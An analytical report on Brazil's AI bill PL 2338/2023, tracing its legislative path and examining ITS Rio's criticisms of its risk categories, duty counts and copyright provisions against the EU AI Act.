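# ITS Rio's positions on Brazil's AI bill PL 2338/2023 and its risk-based approach

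## The bill, its path through Congress and ITS Rio

PL 2338/2023 is a bill in Brazil's Congress to regulate artificial intelligence (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or "bill"). It classifies uses of AI by risk, bans some and imposes extra duties on others. People affected by an AI system would gain rights against those who run it. Companies and public bodies would have duties that depend on whether they build, supply or use the system, and a new national system of regulation and governance, the SIA, would supervise them. In the original text, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, Senator Rodrigo Pacheco (2023) gave the bill's purpose as protecting fundamental rights and securing safe and reliable systems. The Senate passed a rewritten version in December 2024. The lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, received it in March 2025 and, according to the latest news, has not voted on it.

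The Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), a technology policy institute, has analysed the bill since 2024. It thinks the bill fixes its risk categories too early, does too little for innovation and competition, and imposes more duties than the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which the bill resembles. The bill has had many versions, and each criticism applies to a particular one.

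### From the jurists' draft to the Senate vote

In 2022 a committee of jurists from outside Congress wrote the first draft of the bill. Its leading members included Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional matters), and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes. Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the bill in 2023. ITS Rio's *Como regular a Inteligência Artificial* ("How to regulate artificial intelligence") traces his bill directly to the jurists' draft, and that draft in large part to the AI Act, which the European institutions were still negotiating when the jurists wrote it.

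His bill came after others. An opinion article, RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, counted at least four AI bills before the Senate that August. Senators Styvenson Valentim and Veneziano Vital do Rêgo had written two of them, and a third, by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, had already passed the Chamber. The Senate set up a temporary committee to examine the competing bills, with Valentim and Vital do Rêgo as full members, according to a Senate membership note. On 17 August 2023 the members elected Carlos Viana as chair, and Viana named Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur, the member who writes a committee's report and recommends what to do with a bill.

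A rapporteur may also propose a substitute text, a full replacement draft, and Gomes did so repeatedly. He delivered a favourable report with a substitute text in June 2024, Congresso em Foco, a news site on Congress, reported later that year. The committee members took time to study it on 18 June, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), the transcript of a later meeting. Gomes read out a revision on 4 July. The committee put off its decision on 9 July, the same day Senator Marcos Rogério filed requests to postpone the debate and the vote. The next revision came at the end of November, and two more followed within a week.

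How much the text moved in that final week is visible in Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the Senate's official log of the bill. With each revision Gomes listed the senators' amendments that the new text took up, in full or in part. Counting those lists gives the following:

| Revision by Gomes | Amendments accepted in full | Amendments accepted in part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July 2024 | 21 | 20 |
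| 28 November 2024 | 26 | 29 |
| 3 December 2024 | 26 | 58 |
| 5 December 2024 | 27 | 58 |

(One amendment, number 183, appears on both lists in the two December revisions.) The number of partly accepted amendments doubled in five days. On 2 December alone, the committee received 47 new amendments, nearly a quarter of all those senators filed at the committee stage. These counts don't measure how substantial each amendment was, but they are a good reason not to assume that an objection to the July text also applies to the text that passed.

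The committee approved the last of these revisions on 5 December 2024 and asked the full Senate to treat the bill as urgent. Brasil de Fato (2024), a news outlet, reported that the committee voted without a roll call after a deal between the party blocs. The Senate agreed to the urgency request the same day and took up the bill on 10 December. By then senators had filed another 45 amendments. Fourteen were withdrawn by their author, Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31, and the parties dropped their requests for separate votes on particular points. The Senate adopted the committee's text with one wording change, in article 44. Four senators went on record against it: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta.

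With that vote, the Senate also archived seven other AI bills, including Bismarck's, which the deputies had approved. The deputies are now reviewing the Senate text that replaced it.

### In the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, more than three months after the Senate vote. Under article 65 of the Constitution, the Chamber is the reviewing house. If it changes the text, the bill goes back to the Senate, so the Chamber's vote may not be final.

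Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, created a special committee for the bill by an act of 4 April 2025 (Câmara dos Deputados, *Ato da Presidência*, 2025). The committee began work on 20 May. According to Brownpipe, a company blog that followed the proceedings, its members unanimously elected Luísa Canziani as chair, Aguinaldo Ribeiro became rapporteur, and the committee had ten plenary sessions to issue an opinion.

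The committee does not seem to have planned to move so quickly. Its timetable, Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), set aside June to September for public hearings, with the drafting of a report and the committee's debate and vote to follow. The plan also provided for dividing the invited speakers into panels to balance the debate. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a data protection organisation, counted 12 hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025. Its analysis of outside speakers' contributions starts with the second hearing, so the first was probably the committee's opening meeting. The consultation continued after September. *Informação Técnica*, a summary by the Chamber's legislative consultants Carneiro and Fernandes, covers a further committee seminar in Fortaleza on 24 November.

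After that the bill waited for Ribeiro's report. On 9 June 2026 Motta ruled out a vote that week. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported the reasons: Ribeiro had not finished the report, other business was blocking the floor agenda, and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate. The need for talks follows from the constitutional rule. Without a prior agreement, the deputies could spend months on changes that the senators then undo.

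Sobreira (2026), in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*, reported on 17 June that Ribeiro had asked Congress to give priority to a separate bill encouraging investment in data centres and had ruled out writing those incentives into the AI bill. Their exclusion was the only detail about the report that he revealed that month.

By mid-July, Congress had delayed the vote further, until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Companies would meanwhile have no general AI law to follow, but they had to adapt immediately to the Superior Electoral Court's strict requirements for the 2026 campaign. Discussion of the bill continued on 3 August, when the Social Communication Council, an advisory body of Congress, debated whether journalists and other content producers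 should be paid when AI tools use their material, as Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026) reported. Ribeiro was still the rapporteur on 25 August, during the campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

The latest dated news of the bill's position is from 5 November 2026, when *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) reported that it was still in the Chamber. By early December, there was no news of a vote or of a finished report from Ribeiro. It is therefore unknown what Ribeiro would change in the Senate's text, and the version the Senate passed in December 2024 remains the one to go by.

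The current deputies have little time left to vote on the AI bill. Grandi's (2026) *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* reports that on 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess begins on 23 December, with the 2027 budget among the main priorities. That day the Chamber put 16 bills, including one on the taxation of data-centre services, on a fast track that skips the subject committees. The Chamber has also finished voting on a bill on competition in digital markets, which is easy to confuse with the AI bill and is covered in Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. If the AI bill does not reach the floor before the recess, it will most likely be left to the newly elected Chamber, which takes office on 1 February 2027.

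### ITS Rio and its publications on the bill

ITS Rio has contributed to this process in person and in writing. Its director Ronaldo Lemos spoke for it before the Senate's temporary committee on 4 September 2024, at a hearing on self-regulation and good practice held between Gomes's July and November revisions. Senado Federal lists four other speakers: a vice-president of a Washington information technology trade council, a lawyer for Brazil's National Confederation of Industry, a director at a Washington information policy centre, and a lawyer who is also a visiting professor at a law school in Vitória.

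The institute began publishing before any of those revisions. An early report, *Panorama Regulatório de Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, surveyed existing Brazilian law that bears on AI. *Como regular a Inteligência Artificial* then compared ways of regulating AI in several countries. It is undated, but it cites some sources as consulted on 7 February 2024 and describes the AI Act as still in its final negotiations, which places it in early 2024. A technical note on a substitute text (ITS Rio, 2024) followed, with the date 7 May 2024 in its file name. If that date is right, the note concerns a draft that circulated before Gomes's formal report of June. The institute published a further report on the bill in July 2024.

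The comparative report sets out the general view behind ITS Rio's later, more detailed objections. The institute distinguishes three models of regulation. A country can apply its existing laws sector by sector, write a new law specifically for AI, or rely on broad ethical principles. ITS Rio places both the AI Act and the original 2023 bill under the second model. It says a new law makes legislators address what is particular to AI, but can duplicate existing rules and overlook the differences between sectors. It gives the example of credit scoring, where banking rules already cover the use of AI. Adding a general AI law, it says, could raise costs and leave companies less sure of what the law requires.

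The institute also sees weaknesses in the other two models. Sector-by-sector rules can become inconsistent or outdated, and principles are hard to agree on and harder to enforce. It accepts that a country may combine all three models. It therefore concludes only that Brazil should not treat any model as the standard before anyone has tried the alternatives in different settings. It warns in particular against assuming that European solutions are inevitable because of the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the EU's influence on other countries' rules.

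The report offers limited evidence for this argument. It cites Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom, but the measures it describes there, as of early 2024, are mostly advisory papers, an executive order and statements of intent. These show that governments were considering other options, but not whether those options protect people as well as a law like the AI Act or cost companies less.

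In its technical note of May 2024, ITS Rio turned from the choice of model to the way Congress was making the law. It asked for a broad public consultation, citing as precedents the Marco Civil da Internet (Brazil's framework law for the internet) and the LGPD, the general data protection law. It acknowledged that Congress had heard from outsiders about the AI bill, but said that their range was too narrow and that they had been heard only through hearings and technical notes. Its comments on the bill's text covered regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments where companies can try products under adapted rules), small firms and start-ups, and research and development.

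The Chamber has since held its own consultation, with panels meant to bring in many points of view. But the committee's plan again relied on hearings and seminars, and ITS Rio had already found hearings too narrow a format.

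## How the bill sorts AI by risk, and ITS Rio's objections

PL 2338/2023 sorts AI uses into those it bans as "excessive risk", those it calls high risk, and all others, which ITS Rio calls residual uses. The group depends on how a system is used, so the same software can be high risk in a hospital and residual in an accounts office. The full Senate kept these rules as the committee had approved them.

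### The preliminary assessment

The developer, distributor or deployer of an AI system, meaning whoever builds, supplies or uses it, may make the first risk classification. Article 12 allows them to do this through a preliminary assessment, a simplified self-assessment carried out before the system goes on the market or into use. An earlier draft made this assessment mandatory. In *Complementação de Voto*, his revision of 28 November 2024, Gomes changed it to good practice, partly accepting an amendment by Senator Mara Gabrilli. He rejected another amendment that would have deleted the assessment, because he thought it was important for sorting systems by risk.

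A company that carries out the assessment can use the result to show that it complies with the law, and may get priority in conformity checks. Sector regulators decide when a simpler version will do and when companies can skip it. But according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, a set of slides on the Senate text, the assessment is mandatory for generative AI, and the supervising authority can revise any company's classification.

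### Banned uses

Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, a briefing for deputies by a coalition of more than 50 civil society organisations, reprints article 13 in full. The article bans AI systems:

- meant to induce people to behave in ways that harm their own or others' health, safety or other fundamental rights;
- meant to exploit people's vulnerabilities so as to induce such behaviour;
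- meant to assess people's personality, characteristics or past behaviour for the risk that they will offend or reoffend;
- meant to make it possible or easier to produce or spread child sexual abuse material;
- with which public authorities give people a universal score for their social behaviour or personality, and use it in an illegitimate or disproportionate way to decide access to goods, services and public policies;
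- that work as autonomous weapons;
- that identify people remotely by biometrics, in real time, in spaces open to the public. Live facial recognition is the main example.

Only the ban on remote biometric identification has exceptions, and there are four. The authorities may use it in a criminal investigation or trial if a judge has authorised it beforehand, there is reasonable evidence against the person, no other means of proof is available and the offence is not minor. They may use it to look for crime victims and missing people, or when there is a serious and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They may use it to catch someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, if they tell a judge immediately. They may also use it to recapture fugitives and to enforce arrest warrants and court-ordered restrictions. Every use must be proportionate and strictly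 necessary, and a public official must review the system's inference.

The first four bans depend on the system's purpose. Gomes's November draft banned tools that make child abuse material possible, whatever their makers intended, but the text now before the Chamber applies the words "with the purpose of" to this ban too. Coalizão Direitos na Rede objects that a tool capable of producing such material would be legal unless it was built for that purpose. It wants the words deleted because intent is hard to prove. The bill does not apply to national defence, so its ban on autonomous weapons would seem to concern mainly the police and private users.

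The coalition wants a complete ban on live biometric identification for public security. It says the bill's exceptions legalise much of what Brazilian police already do, and that the bill does not assign the permitted uses to any risk group. The high-risk list does leave this gap, since it covers biometric systems only if they recognise emotions. But the gap is smaller than the coalition suggests, because public authorities that use biometrics to identify people must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of the effects on fundamental rights (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024, *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*).

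### High-risk uses and the power to add to them

Zanatta and Rielli wrote their analysis for Data Privacy Brasil, which contributed to the jurists' draft and supports the bill. They list the twelve high-risk uses in article 14 of the committee's text:

| Area | High-risk use | Conditions and exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Safety of traffic control, water and electricity networks | Significant risk to people or essential services; the system must be decisive |
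| Education | Selecting, grading or monitoring students | Must be a determining factor in selection or progress; monitoring for safety alone is exempt |
| Employment | Hiring, promotion, dismissal, performance evaluation | None |
| Essential services | Deciding who gets or keeps them, including welfare | None |
| Emergency services | Ranking calls by priority | None |
| Justice | Helping judges establish facts or apply the law | Risk to individual freedoms or democracy; administrative tasks are exempt |
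| Autonomous vehicles | Driving in public areas | Significant risk to physical safety |
| Health | Aiding diagnoses and medical procedures | Significant risk to physical and mental health |
| Crime analysis | Police searches of large datasets for patterns and profiles | None |
| Administrative investigations | Judging evidence, or predicting offences from profiles | None |
| Biometrics | Recognising emotions | Confirming a person's identity is exempt |
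| Borders | Deciding who may enter the country | None |

In Gomes's November draft, the entry on infrastructure covered only systems that were *not* decisive for the service, which would have left out the most important ones. The draft also exempted AI that serves as an intermediate tool without influencing a decision, or that performs a narrow procedural task.

Article 15 lets the SIA, the bill's supervisory system, make the list of high-risk uses more specific and add new ones. It must consider the likelihood and severity of harm and base its decision on at least one listed criterion. The November draft had eleven: unlawful effects on access to public or essential services; high potential for damage or discrimination; significant effects on vulnerable groups; how far the harm can be reversed; a record of past harm; how hard the system is to inspect and control; systemic dangers, such as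 those to cybersecurity; the extent and likelihood of the risk, set against safeguards and benefits; human health; information integrity, free expression and democracy; and the development of children and adolescents. Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes removed the provision on information integrity and democracy on 5 December at the opposition's request.

He had already deleted large-scale deployment as a criterion in November, on the grounds that most AI systems learn from large amounts of data. That reason does not justify the deletion, because the risk of large-scale deployment comes from the number of people affected, and a system can learn from a lot of data but have few users.

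Brasil de Fato described a push in late 2024 to stop the SIA from adding new high-risk uses, but Zanatta and Rielli confirm that this power survived in the committee's text. Before using it, the regulators must let the public take part and must analyse the new rule's impact (article 16). The coalition says the list of bans is also open to additions, but in Gomes's draft, articles 15 and 16 concern only high-risk uses, so a new ban would probably need a new law.

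The bill classes any AI use not covered by articles 13 and 14 as residual. The AI Act divides the remaining uses into limited risk, which is subject to transparency rules, and minimal risk, which is left to self-regulation, but the Brazilian bill keeps them in one category. People affected by a residual use still have the right to privacy, to non-discrimination and to know that they are dealing with AI. ITS Rio counts more than 20 duties that apply to such uses.

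### The case against fixed categories

ITS Rio raised its objections before much of this detail existed. It set them out most fully in its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), which it finished on 8 May 2024, two weeks after Gomes's office released the draft the note discusses.

ITS Rio argues that Congress should have evidence of how probable and how serious the harm is before it bans a use or labels it high risk, and that this evidence should come from an analysis of the effects on markets and fundamental rights. It saw no sign of such an analysis behind the draft. Without one, it says, a list can leave some groups unprotected and assume harms that do not exist. The text that the Senate passed meets this objection only for future additions. Regulators must analyse impacts before they add a use, but the twelve uses already on the list and the seven bans became part of the bill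 without that requirement. The jurists did hear 54 speakers at their public hearings and receive 103 written submissions, according to *Parecer*, the June report by Gomes (2024), but this kind of consultation does not measure the probability or severity of harm.

ITS Rio also found at least three ways of defining risk in both the AI Act and the draft: by the features of the use, by its sector, and by the company's place in the supply chain. It says these may conflict but gives no example. The Senate text contains one. Article 13 bans systems meant to assess people's traits or past behaviour for the risk of offending. Article 14 permits systems that administrative authorities use to predict offences from personal profiles, listing them as high risk. A company that sells such a system cannot easily tell which article applies to it. The supply chain seems a smaller problem, since in the November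 draft a company's place in it determines the company's duties, not how risky the use is. It matters most for general-purpose models, whose developers may not know what their customers will do with them.

ITS Rio's remaining objection is that the list will become outdated, because categories fixed in advance cannot anticipate how people will understand AI in the near future. It also says the draft had become more fragmented with every revision. It therefore asked Congress to remove risk grading from the statute and let each sector review its uses of AI at predictable intervals, setting the grades and duties based on evidence. For support, ITS Rio could cite the federal audit court (TCU), which warned that excessive or premature regulation could harm innovation. Gomes's June report acknowledged that warning.

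In July 2024 Senator Mecias de Jesus filed a similar proposal in the Senate committee, an amendment that would have had sectoral authorities analyse regulatory impacts to define and regulate high-risk AI. Gomes rejected it, saying that his revisions already gave those authorities a larger role. His November draft lets them specify which uses count as high risk under each heading of article 14, and lets companies petition against a high-risk label. He presented this as a move away from Europe's precautionary approach, towards more regulation after the fact. The draft gives ITS Rio part of what it wanted, but keeps the headings in the law.

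### Counting high-risk systems: the "100 IA" study

ITS Rio later asked for smaller changes. Its *100 IA*, published in September 2024 at the earliest, recommends more flexible regulation that keeps the risk-based model. It also calls for clearer wording of the high-risk uses, which assumes the law will keep a list of them.

For the study, ITS Rio classified 110 Brazilian applications under the bill, using Gomes's report of 7 June 2024. It followed the example of appliedAI, a German organisation that had classified more than 100 systems under the AI Act. ITS Rio found the applications through enquiries to various sectors (with help from the Brazilian AI association ABRIA), Brazilian periodicals, and searches in health, agribusiness, education and finance. For each one, it recorded the problem the tool addresses, how it works, where in Brazil it comes from and the main sector it serves.

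ITS Rio judged 38 of the 110 applications, or 35%, to be potentially high risk. It compares this with 18% in the appliedAI study and 10% of systems on the market in the EU's 2021 impact assessment. It argues that if the sample even partly reflects the Brazilian market, the bill would heavily burden a third of that market.

Health accounts for 17 of the 38, education for 5 and the justice system for 4. Hiring and administrative investigations have 3 each, and essential services, emergency calls and biometrics have 2 each. Five headings on the June list are empty: critical infrastructure, autonomous vehicles, crime analysis, border control and automated content distribution. ITS Rio suggests this means the bill's categories do not reflect the market, but that does not follow. A legislature may list border control because of the harm a single system can do, and enquiries among business sectors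 are unlikely to turn up many police or border systems.

ITS Rio's complaint about vague wording is stronger. It gives two health examples: a system that analyses scans to calculate a cancer patient's radiation dose, and one that uses books and scientific articles to keep doctors up to date. ITS Rio says that both might count as "aiding" diagnoses and medical procedures, although they are clearly not equally risky. But the entry also requires a significant risk to people's physical and mental integrity, a condition that ITS Rio quotes elsewhere in the study but omits when discussing the examples. This condition would probably separate the two, since a wrong dose injures the patient directly, while a bad summary can affect the patient only through a doctor's decisions. Some doubt remains because the entry does not define how much risk is significant.

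The percentages are harder to rely on. ITS Rio warns that its sample does not represent the Brazilian market. Yet it treats the concentration in health, agribusiness and education, 83% of the sample, as a sign that Brazil differs from Europe, where appliedAI found mostly marketing, customer service and human resources systems. ITS Rio made specific searches in four sectors, including those three. According to its title, appliedAI's study covers systems "in enterprise functions", where one would expect many marketing tools and few diagnostic ones.

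Health tools make up 42% of the Brazilian sample, or about 46 applications. If all 17 matches under the health heading are health tools and the other 21 matches are not, 37% of health tools are high risk, against 33% of the other 64 applications. On that assumption, the large share of health tools does not by itself explain why the Brazilian figure is higher than appliedAI's 18%. Ten of the 21 other matches would also have to be health tools for the rate outside health to fall to 18%.

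Those 21 are hard to explain, however. Agribusiness, which ITS Rio treats as residual, makes up about 28 of the 64 applications outside health. Education makes up about 18, with 5 matches under its heading. The remaining 19 or so tools, in finance, law and other fields, would have to account for the other 16 matches. Perhaps nearly all of them are high risk, or perhaps tools from the larger sectors appear under headings such as hiring and biometrics. Some tools may also match more than one heading, in which case fewer than 38 are high risk. ITS Rio's table gives its total as a number of "matches", so it doesn't show whether any tool was counted more than once.

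The word "potentially" makes the comparison with Europe even less reliable. ITS Rio reports only appliedAI's 18% figure and does not explain how appliedAI treated systems it could not classify, although, according to its subtitle, the appliedAI study aimed to identify users' uncertainties. If appliedAI counted those systems separately, the Brazilian figure includes cases that the European one leaves out.

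The list also changed after ITS Rio did its count. ITS Rio checked that the July revision made no difference, but more revisions followed. The committee removed social media algorithms from the list, as ANPR (2024), the association of federal prosecutors, noted, but this does not affect the result because ITS Rio had found no such tools. Gomes also narrowed the education entry to exempt support and administrative tools, some of which ITS Rio had called hard to classify. If all five education cases dropped out, 33 of the 110 applications would remain, or 30%. If the two biometric tools also dropped out because neither recognises emotions, the share would be 28%. The health entry, which accounts for nearly half the matches, stayed essentially the same.

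### The supporters' reply

Coalizão Direitos na Rede argues that sorting by risk keeps the burden proportionate, because the heaviest duties fall only on those who create the greatest risks to fundamental rights. Each company learns from the preliminary assessment whether those duties apply to it.

This defence depends on companies doing the assessment, which the Senate text leaves optional for most. The coalition wants the assessment to be mandatory, but would let regulators simplify or waive it for small firms and start-ups. It says this would not slow innovation, because the bill already exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Small firms with high-risk products would still have the same duties as large ones, because otherwise, the coalition argues, large groups could avoid the law by leaving risky development to small firms and then buying them.

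The coalition agrees with ITS Rio that the technology changes too fast for a closed list. It concludes that regulators should update the list under articles 15 and 16, and that sectoral authorities should decide the technical questions in their own markets.

The coalition would also lengthen the high-risk list. It wants to restore credit scoring, which ITS Rio gives as an example of a use that existing rules already cover, and cites studies on the risk of unfair discrimination. It also wants to restore large-scale content recommendation and move emotion recognition to the list of bans. The coalition claims that the heavy duties would be proportionate, but it does not estimate how many systems would be high risk under the present list or its own, so it does not answer ITS Rio's question about how widely those duties would apply.

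## Rights, duties and copyright: what ITS Rio counted

The Senate text gives some rights to everyone an AI system affects and reserves others for people affected by high-risk systems. Article 5 lists the general rights: to be informed in advance, to privacy and data protection, and to non-discrimination, including the correction of biased results. Companies must inform people with standard icons and symbols, and must use clear language with vulnerable groups. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) objects that the bill defines vulnerability but not "vulnerable group", the term it mostly uses.

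Articles 6 to 9 apply to high-risk systems and let people ask for an explanation of a decision, contest it and demand human oversight. The information must be free, easy to obtain and in accessible language, and companies must tell people how to exercise these rights.

Pacheco's original bill gave people broader rights. In AGORA's English translation, *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), anyone affected by an AI system could ask for an explanation and had to receive it within 15 days, extendable once. People could contest a decision or ask for human review if it had relevant legal effects or significantly affected their interests, whether or not the system was on the high-risk list. The list matters more in the Senate text because, if a harmful use is missing from it, the company avoids the heavier duties and the people affected lose their right under the bill to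 an explanation.

### Impact assessments and generative AI

Articles 25 to 28 require developers and deployers of high-risk systems to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before the system goes on the market. They must share it, keep it up to date and report unexpected risks, and the developer must publish the conclusions. In June 2024, ITS Rio listed further duties from earlier drafts, which were to use a professional team, involve the public where possible and consider even speculative evidence if a system could do irreversible harm. Its list for the Senate text includes none of these.

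Articles 29 to 32 cover general-purpose AI, which has many uses, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The developer must first assess the expected risks, including systemic ones. Article 30 requires the developer to describe the model, document its tests and remaining risks, use lawfully collected data, publish information about the training data, reduce energy use and write clear instructions. According to Senado Federal, article 31 in the committee's last drafts dealt with foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment and the integrity of information. Article 32 requires services that use an API, an interface that lets other software call a model, to cooperate with the authorities.

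### Copyright and AI training

*Indicação 76/2026* (Gandelman, 2026) reprints the bill's copyright articles in full. Article 62 requires developers to publish a summary of the protected works they used, subject to trade secrecy. Article 64 lets rights holders forbid the use of their works in AI development. Article 65 requires anyone who uses protected works to train or develop AI to pay the rights holders, who may negotiate collectively or directly and may also agree to free use. The price must be reasonable and proportionate, and must reflect the company's size and how much the AI's output competes with the original works. Only rights holders who live in Brazil, or in countries that give Brazilians equivalent protection, can claim payment.

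Article 63 exempts scientific, research and educational institutions, museums, public archives and libraries. They must have lawful access to the works, have no commercial purpose and use only what they need. Their use must not harm the rights holders' economic interests or compete with the normal exploitation of the works. The exemption does not cover institutions tied to a for-profit company that supplies AI. A start-up would have to pay to train a model that a qualifying university could train without paying.

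ITS Rio does not seem to have published a paper on copyright and AI training. But Sérgio Branco, another of its directors, told a hearing on 10 September 2025 that he was speaking in the institute's name, according to the Chamber's transcript. His main argument rests on the Berne Convention, the principal copyright treaty, under which an author's protection depends on the law of the country where the author claims it. If a company trains a model abroad on Brazilian books, their authors must sue there, under rules that may allow training without payment. Branco concludes that an expensive Brazilian regime would drive training out of the country, so authors would go unpaid and Brazil would lose the chance to develop competitive models.

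He also objects that article 65 directs payment to rights holders, who are often not the authors. A writer who has signed away the economic rights may receive nothing and still lose work to the AI system.

In the slides *Direitos Autorais e Inteligência Artificial Generativa*, Branco (2025) proposes making text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works for patterns, free of charge. Companies would pay only where a rights holder has opted out or the work needs a licence. He also asks for a machine-readable format for the disclosure summaries and a rule that output substantially reproducing a protected work is an infringement even if the training was lawful. In article 63, he would replace the ban on commercial purposes with a ban on competing with the work's normal exploitation. The article already contains the second ban, so the change would only delete the first.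 It would not help start-ups unless Congress also widened the list of exempt institutions.

According to the Senado Federal transcript of the Social Communication Council's hearing on 3 August 2026, Branco added that large technology companies can afford licences but start-ups and non-profits may be unable to. He asked for gradual or differentiated payment according to size. Article 65 already makes size a factor in the price, but it does not exempt companies for being small.

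Luca Schirru, a regulation specialist at Ibict, Brazil's institute for scientific information, agreed at the same hearing that the duty would in practice apply only to those who train models in Brazil. He still wants large commercial generative AI companies to pay, and suggested a federal levy on them to help individual creators. He would also restore journalism to the exemption, after the latest version removed it. He said reporters use data mining to track disinformation, which does not produce substitutes for the works they analyse.

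In slides that the Câmara dos Deputados published, the Culture Ministry argues that systems trained abroad must still respect Brazilian law when companies offer them in Brazil. Branco doubts that a duty to pay for foreign training would be compatible with international law. The relocation argument depends heavily on whether Brazil can lawfully require that payment, because a company gains little by moving its training if it owes the same amount anyway. Branco showed that Europe and the United States allow some training without payment, but gave no evidence of how much a Brazilian charge would influence where companies train their systems.

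Rights holders have pressed for these rules since at least April 2024, when they asked senators to protect creators and performers in the bill, in a letter published by the record companies' association Pro-Música Brasil (2024). Zanatta and Rielli report that audiovisual artists later campaigned for attribution, fair payment and a right to object. Carla Egydio, of the digital journalism association Ajor, told the deputies in September 2025 that generative AI depends on protected content, and that without a copyright chapter the courts would have to decide case by case. Some rights holders consider even the research exemption too broad. According to another set of slides from Câmara dos Deputados, it breaches the Berne Convention, which permits exceptions only in "certain special cases", because it allows many kinds of institution to use works on a large scale.

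The think tank Instituto Millenium sides with developers. In slides from the Câmara dos Deputados, it argues that a machine learns from works without copying them, and that start-ups would bear the costs too. It proposes that developers name only the databases they used. Senator Mecias de Jesus had proposed an exemption for data mining in AI research or development that was not limited to particular institutions, but the Senate kept the narrower exemption. Gandelman, who chairs the copyright committee of the Brazilian lawyers' institute, says that by July 2026 deputies were discussing whether to delete all or part of the copyright section.

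### 68 duties against 43

The copyright rules also affect ITS Rio's best-known figure, its count of the bill's duties. The *Matriz comparada de obrigações*, dated 23 June 2025, finds 68 duties in the Senate text and 43 in the AI Act. Of the 68, 14 apply to any use, 31 to high-risk uses, 9 to generative AI and 14 to the public sector.

ITS Rio adapted the method from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, which had listed the AI Act's duties by type of use and by the companies they bind. For Brazil, ITS Rio added the public-sector category and reduced the six European roles to developer, distributor and deployer. It calls the work preliminary and has repeated the count as the bill changed:

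| Date of count | Duties in the bill | Duties in the AI Act | Public-sector duties in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2024 | 58 | 39 | 10 |
| 11 June 2024 | 69 | 39 | 14 |
| 28 November 2024 | 56 | 39 | 12 |
| 23 June 2025 | 68 | 43 | 14 |

ITS Rio's first count, *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2024), left the original list of European duties unchanged. The 2025 edition counts 43 European duties, four more than before, but does not list them or explain the additions. The AI Act had been in force since August 2024, so the rise after November must come from how the duties were coded. The IAPP may have revised its list, or ITS Rio may have divided some duties differently.

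Coding also affects the Brazilian total. In November 2024, ITS Rio gave four rows to article 18, on the governance of high-risk systems, and one to payment for protected works. In 2025, it gave them thirteen and four. These twelve extra rows equal the net increase from 56 to 68, although other rows were added and removed. The descriptions of article 18 differ enough to suggest that the committee had rewritten it, so coding explains only part of the change. The 2024 editions were also flawed, because they included the criteria for classifying systems among the duties, and the November edition listed two provisions twice.

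The larger problem is that the Brazilian and European duties are counted in different units. The European duties shown in the 2024 editions are mostly whole articles. The AI Act's impact assessment, for example, is one duty even though it includes notifying the authority of the results, while the Brazilian assessment takes up seven rows in 2025. The 68 Brazilian duties come from 24 articles. Comparing 68 duties with 43 is therefore a poor way to measure the difference between the bill and the AI Act. The article count doesn't prove that the bill is lighter, however, since a single article can demand a great deal.

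The duties also differ greatly in weight. A public body's duty to seek to promote Portuguese culture and language counts as much as a full impact assessment. Two rows list a duty for distributors to make sure that a high-risk system meets the governance rules before it reaches the market. Another lists the preliminary assessment as a duty for any use, although the Senate made it optional for most systems. ITS Rio also describes article 30 as requiring developers to publish their training dataset. A representative of the journalists' federation Fenaj told the deputies that the article requires only a summary, which would be far less onerous.

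Five of the 14 duties for "any use" are about copyright, and ITS Rio marks them as applying only to developers. One is a duty to disclose, and the other four are parts of the duty to pay. All five apply only when a developer uses protected works, so a company that trains a model entirely on its own data would have none of these duties.

No company has all 68 duties unless it develops, distributes and deploys the same system. Adding up the marks in ITS Rio's table gives the maximum for each role:

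| Role | Any use | High risk | Generative AI | Public sector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 14 | 23 | 9 | 14 | 60 |
| Deployer | 8 | 21 | 0 | 14 | 43 |
| Distributor | 7 | 15 | 0 | 14 | 36 |

Without the public-sector duties, a developer has at most 46 duties under the Brazilian bill, compared with 41 in ITS Rio's count of the AI Act. For distributors, the figures are 22 and 14. The difference for private developers is much smaller than in the headline figures, even though the count divides the Brazilian articles more finely.

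ITS Rio's finding about who bears the duties is more reliable. ITS Rio found that 34 of the 68 Brazilian duties fall on all three roles, whereas few European duties apply to everyone. Counting articles instead of duties changes the result little, since 13 of the 24 Brazilian articles contain at least one duty for all three roles. A distributor with no control over a model's design could reasonably object to sharing the duty to explain the model's decisions.

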